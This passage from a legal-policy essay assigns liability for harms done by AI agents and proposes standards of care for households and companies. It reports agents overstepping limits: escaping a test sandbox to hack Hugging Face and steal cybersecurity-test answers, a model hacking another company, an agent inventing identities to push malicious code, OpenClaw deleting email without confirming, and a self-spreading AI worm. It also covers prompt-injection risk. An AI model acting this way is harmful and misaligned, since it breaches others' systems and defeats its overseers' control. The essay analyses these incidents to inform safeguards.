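Once the attack became known, it was reasonable to expect the owners to remove OpenClaw and replace any passwords it could have read. Programmers can act on such a warning more easily than a household with an unbranded camera can, so a duty to do so suits them well. Their employers could also have taken precautions beforehand, such as trying updates on a few machines first or restricting what programmers' tools may install. These might not have caught this particular update, but a company whose laptops hold customers'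 records has good reason to take them.

Other owners installed OpenClaw deliberately but left its control page open to the internet. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of these pages in a quick search, and the company SecurityScorecard later counted at least 220,000 exposed copies, according to Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear*. O'Reilly warned that a stranger who reached such a page could read the agent's passwords, give it orders and filter what its owner saw. An owner who checked the agent's messages every day might therefore notice nothing wrong.

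These owners had more control than Cline's users, because they could have kept the page private. They also had some warning, since Steinberger told Bloomberg News in February that the program and its security were works in progress, as The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reported. But few households read interviews with software developers. A clear warning during installation, or a control page that is private by default, would reach many more owners.

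### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI developed the models involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, started the agents and controlled the test environment. It may have rented some of the machines, but that matters little because no hardware owner knew more about the test or had more power over it. The agents escaped a "sandbox", an environment meant to be isolated. They then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

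The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face's investigation found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and indicated that they were after the answers to a cybersecurity test. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* reported that Hugging Face had noticed an autonomous agent system at work. Hugging Face stopped the agents days before OpenAI traced them to its own test.

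California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI removes or omits safeguards from experimental models, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. He adds that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

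No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. That defence could also hurt OpenAI, because a problem that every lab knows about is easier to foresee. Anthropic has said that its Claude models breached three companies' systems after April. VicNews reported in *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026) that an OpenAI agent had also hacked Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. However, an earlier incident counts as a warning only if the company knew about it.

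A duty to prevent would have made the biggest difference here. OpenAI could have kept the test off the internet, watched the agents while they worked and halted them at the first sign of escape. It has since announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. A duty to act on a warning would have done little, because Hugging Face had already stopped the agents by the time OpenAI knew they were its own.

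A duty to pay depends on somebody claiming the money, and Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has no plans to sue. Public authorities have acted instead. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Fifteen states jointly demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

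California relies on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so it doesn't have to prove that Hugging Face lost money. It seeks court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, and the orders would matter much more. The penalties would be far higher if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled.

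Responsibility is harder to assign when one organisation tests another's model. Meta blamed Irregular, an outside testing company, for a misconfiguration that gave a Meta model internet access. The model then hacked another company. The British government's AI Security Institute was testing agents that used Anthropic's Mythos model when one invented online identities to pressure a software project to accept malicious code. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *'Going rogue'* that the project's maintainer refused.

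Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who describes a "shell game" in which designers, deployers, clients and users can all say that nobody yet knows who is responsible. For tests, a fairly simple rule would settle most of this by requiring whoever controls the environment to contain the agents, and the developer to tell that party what the model can do.

### A worm on stolen computing power

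A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested one driven by an open-weight AI model. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. On average, the worm copied itself to about 20 machines, or 62% of the network. It ran on computing power stolen from those machines.

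The researchers had put the weaknesses there on purpose, so the 62% isn't a forecast for a well-maintained office. They also chose not to make the worm good at hiding, though a criminal would probably try to. The result does show that an agent can spread without an operator's account, a rented server or a developer's permission.

The owner of a machine infected in this way is in much the same position as the owner of a Mirai-infected camera. A company might notice a computer working hard all night, but a household probably wouldn't. Installing updates and replacing weak passwords would close some of the openings. But Guan and colleagues warn that fixing one weakness doesn't protect a machine against everything such a worm could try, so an owner could take sensible precautions and still lose control.

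Acting on a warning would help, but only if most owners did it quickly. If 20 infected machines belonged to 20 people and 16 of them disconnected within a day, four copies would remain and could spread again. An ISP that quarantined all 20 connections could keep the worm from reaching anyone else, though the copies would still run on the owners' machines. The experiment tested neither response. Making the owners pay afterwards would be hard to justify, for the same reason that German law normally excuses a car's keeper after a theft.

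### What negligence and agency law already require

Someone who sues over an agent's actions in the United States will most likely claim negligence, according to Independent Tribune. They could sue the company that created the agent, the one that deployed it, or a company whose weak security let it in, and those defendants could then make claims against one another. In the gym case, the stranger could in theory sue Andrew, Anthropic and the maker of the booking software, although a missed exercise class would hardly justify legal action.

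Victims may not have to explain what went on inside the model. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, compares an agent to a driverless car that runs a red light. A court can infer fault from the car's running the light alone. The comparison works for an agent that breaks into a stranger's account, but less well for one that makes a plausible payment to the wrong supplier, because careful people make that mistake too.

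Laws against hacking are hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a computer and no human chose to do so. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish it in such cases. On 5 August 2026 an appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the Act against Perplexity, whose AI agents had covertly accessed Amazon customers' accounts. But those agents were acting on behalf of human users, so the ruling offers little guidance on agents that go well beyond their instructions.

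The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. The victim therefore has to show that a person or company was at fault. Agency law would otherwise seem a more natural source of rules, because it covers people who act for others. An employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee does in the course of work, even if the employer was careful. If the same rule applied to software, a company would be liable for nearly everything its agents did on the job.

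This still leaves companies more exposed to liability than households. If an employee carelessly gives an AI agent the payroll login, the employer is liable for that carelessness. A company also can't easily avoid responsibility by treating its software as a separate party. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

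Contracts can shift the cost between the parties who sign them. After Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the site's terms made users "solely responsible" for whatever their agents did, Gizmodo reported. That could help Meta in a dispute with a user, but it would not prevent a stranger from suing Meta, because the stranger never agreed to the terms.

### New rules in California, Europe and Washington

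Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The defendant can still raise other defences, such as that their conduct did not lead to the injury or that other people share the blame. The law creates no new duty, so the victim still needs a claim such as negligence.

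Under AB 316, a Californian in Andrew's position could not simply blame the agent, but could argue that nobody would expect a gym booking to lead to a break-in. The programmers who received OpenClaw through Cline would have a better defense, because they didn't develop that agent or choose to use it. A firm that only rents out hardware could probably make the same argument.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive instead holds makers liable for defective products, including software, sold after 9 December 2026. A court can presume the defect or its effect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely. The maker also can't reduce its liability to the victim by blaming an intruder who exploited the defect. These rules would help someone if an intruder's agent exploited a badly protected program to destroy their family photographs.

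The directive would do little for the other victims in these incidents. The stranger at the gym suffered no injury, property damage or loss of data. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company, and only individuals can. Free software that volunteers publish outside any business is exempt. The directive also does not cover a household or company that merely used an agent badly, so national negligence law applies in those cases. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

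In Washington, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Such a rule would shift liability for the gym incident from Andrew towards Anthropic. OpenAI, as both developer and operator, would be liable for an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

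It would be much less useful against the worm, because a criminal who releases a worm intends it to spread. Prompt injection falls between these cases, since the attacker intends the harm but neither the developer nor the user does. A final bill would need to specify whose intention counts.

### Should whoever deploys an agent pay regardless of fault?

Negligence law leaves victims without compensation when an agent causes harm even though everyone took reasonable care. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online essay prompted by the Hugging Face attack, would close this gap by treating an agent's actions as those of whoever deployed it. Its main argument is close to Calabresi's, that the party most able to prevent a harm should pay for it every time. Under negligence, that party may instead spend money on procedures that make it look blameless.

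A commenter on the essay argues that negligence law may discourage companies from testing their models, because a company that finds a danger and releases the model anyway creates evidence against itself. If the company has to pay for harm regardless of fault, it loses nothing by testing and may avoid a claim.

In the proposal's examples, whoever runs the model is liable, whether or not they own the machine. Anthropic is liable if it runs Claude on Google's machines. Google is liable if it runs somebody else's open-weight model on its own machines, and so is a person who runs one at home or in a rented cloud. Another commenter worried that charging hardware owners would force them to monitor their customers, and the author replied that the proposal doesn't charge the owners.

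It is less clear who "deploys" an agent such as Andrew's. The AI Incident Database lists the user as the deployer, but the program used a model that presumably ran on Anthropic's servers. In the discussion, the essay's author suggests that the company running the model should be liable if an innocuous request leads to a crime. Under that test, Anthropic would probably pay for the first round of bookings. Andrew's request to jump the queue was less innocuous, and a court could spend a long time deciding whether it was innocuous enough, which is the kind of dispute no-fault liability was meant to avoid.

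The essay would extend this liability to criminal law and judge intent by looking at the AI. Several commenters objected. One pointed out that the owner of a dog that bites someone may have to pay for the stitches, but isn't treated as having bitten the victim. This is a convincing objection to prosecuting deployers, especially individuals, who could go to prison where a company would pay a fine. It doesn't count against making deployers pay compensation.

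Hamdani's worry about ISPs applies here too, since a company that pays for every mistake may refuse useful work. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. He still expects negligence claims to push companies towards better testing and controls, as they have in computer security, although negligence is hard to prove while people disagree about what safe practice is.

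Deployers may also be unable to pay. A business could set up a shell company to run its riskiest agents and let it go bankrupt after an accident. If a criminal deploys the agent, as with the unwanted copies of OpenClaw or a real version of the Toronto worm, the victim gains another legal claim but can't find the person to sue.

No-fault liability makes the most sense for a firm that runs powerful agents in an environment it controls and has the money to pay for their mistakes. Many legal systems already apply it to dangerous activities such as blasting, and testing an agent's hacking skills with its safeguards removed is reasonably comparable. Negligence is a better standard for a household that uses an agent to book exercise classes, because the household can't inspect the model and has little influence over how it behaves.

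### What insurers are doing

Strict liability can also fail to give households enough reason to take precautions, because owners can't lose more than they have. In an example with invented numbers, an agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of doing €200,000 of harm to strangers, so the expected harm is €200. Safer settings would cost the owner €30 a year in lost convenience and reduce the expected harm by 90%, or €180. But if the owner has only €20,000 to lose, the settings reduce the owner's own expected loss by just €18, so the owner would be better off without them.

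Insurance could correct this. If an insurer charged €200 a year for an agent with risky settings and €20 for one with safe settings, the owner would save €180 in premiums by spending €30. The victim could also collect the full €200,000. Such pricing works only if the insurer can check the settings and estimate the risk, and insurers have very few past claims to work from.

Some large insurers have instead sought to limit their cover for AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from certain policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that point. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A company could therefore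 lose any cover it has for its agents when its policy is renewed.

Specialist insurers, by contrast, are expanding cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that don't work as promised. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard. These products are for businesses. A household usually has only the liability cover in its home insurance, which is mainly for injuries and property damage and so may not pay if an agent takes money from a stranger's bank account.

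Many agents can run on the same model, so one faulty update could bring thousands of claims on the same day. Compulsory insurance for every agent would be premature while insurers can't price that risk. Legislators could start with firms that run agents capable of serious hacking, and require them to hold either insurance or enough money of their own to pay a large claim.

### Reasonable care by a household and by a company

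ASD already gives separate advice to individuals and organisations, and a legal standard should treat them separately too. A household has no security staff and may not understand what the agent is doing. A company can hire help, usually gives its agents access to other people's money or records, and earns something by taking the risk. The division below is a proposal based on these differences.

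| | Household | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and installing | Gets the program from its official source, keeps its safe defaults and allows automatic updates | Approves each agent program, lists where it runs and tries updates on a few machines first |
| Access | Doesn't connect bank accounts or work systems without a spending limit | Gives each agent its own login, with access only to what its task needs |
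| Isolation | None beyond keeping the control page off the internet | Runs agents on separate machines or in restricted environments |
| Approval | Approves payments, deletions and anything that changes another person's account | Does the same, and requires a second person for large or irreversible actions |
| Monitoring | Looks into anything odd that it notices | Keeps logs that the agent can't alter and has somebody read the alerts |
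| After a credible warning | Disconnects the machine within a day and asks for help | Halts the agent within an hour, preserves the evidence and tells those affected |

A program setting has to enforce the requirement that an agent get approval before acting, because the agent may not follow an instruction to ask. Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but in February 2026 it began deleting her email in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. If an expert's instruction can fail like this, a court shouldn't find a household careless merely because the same instruction failed. The incident also supports requiring owners to know how to disconnect the machine, which nearly anyone can learn.

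The two standards differ most in the isolation row. James Wilson, a technology editor whom Krebs on Security interviewed, would not feel comfortable running an agent without a virtual machine (a sealed-off computer simulated in software), a separate network and strict firewall rules. He thinks many people simply start one on their laptop. His precautions are a reasonable minimum for a company with technical staff, but few households could set them up.

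A simpler test might suit households better: whether the agent has what the programmer Simon Willison warns is a "lethal trifecta" of abilities, which are reading private data, receiving material from strangers and sending messages out. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over the data. A household can avoid the combination by removing any one ability, but an agent that answers email, a popular use, needs all three. In that case, the household could reasonably rely on approving each message before the agent sends it, and stop using the agent if it ever sends one without approval.

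Duties should depend on how much harm an agent could do as well as on the size of the organisation. A self-employed accountant who lets an agent into clients' bank accounts from a laptop at home should meet the company standard for those accounts, because the clients could lose as much as a large firm's clients could. A small café that uses an agent to write its menu should not have to hire anyone to read alerts.

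Firms that test dangerous abilities should meet a stricter standard than either column sets. They should keep the test environment off the internet unless the test needs a connection, have people watching who can halt every agent at once, and report each escape to a regulator even if it did no apparent harm. If this rule had been in force, regulators would have learned of OpenAI's earlier incidents as they happened and could have asked about its test environment before July.

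Courts could also use records to decide who bears the burden of proof. A company that should have kept logs but can't produce them should have to show that it took care, since it controlled the missing evidence. A household should not bear that burden just because it has no logs, but if its agent is still running after the household has had a clear warning and enough time to act, the household should have to explain why.
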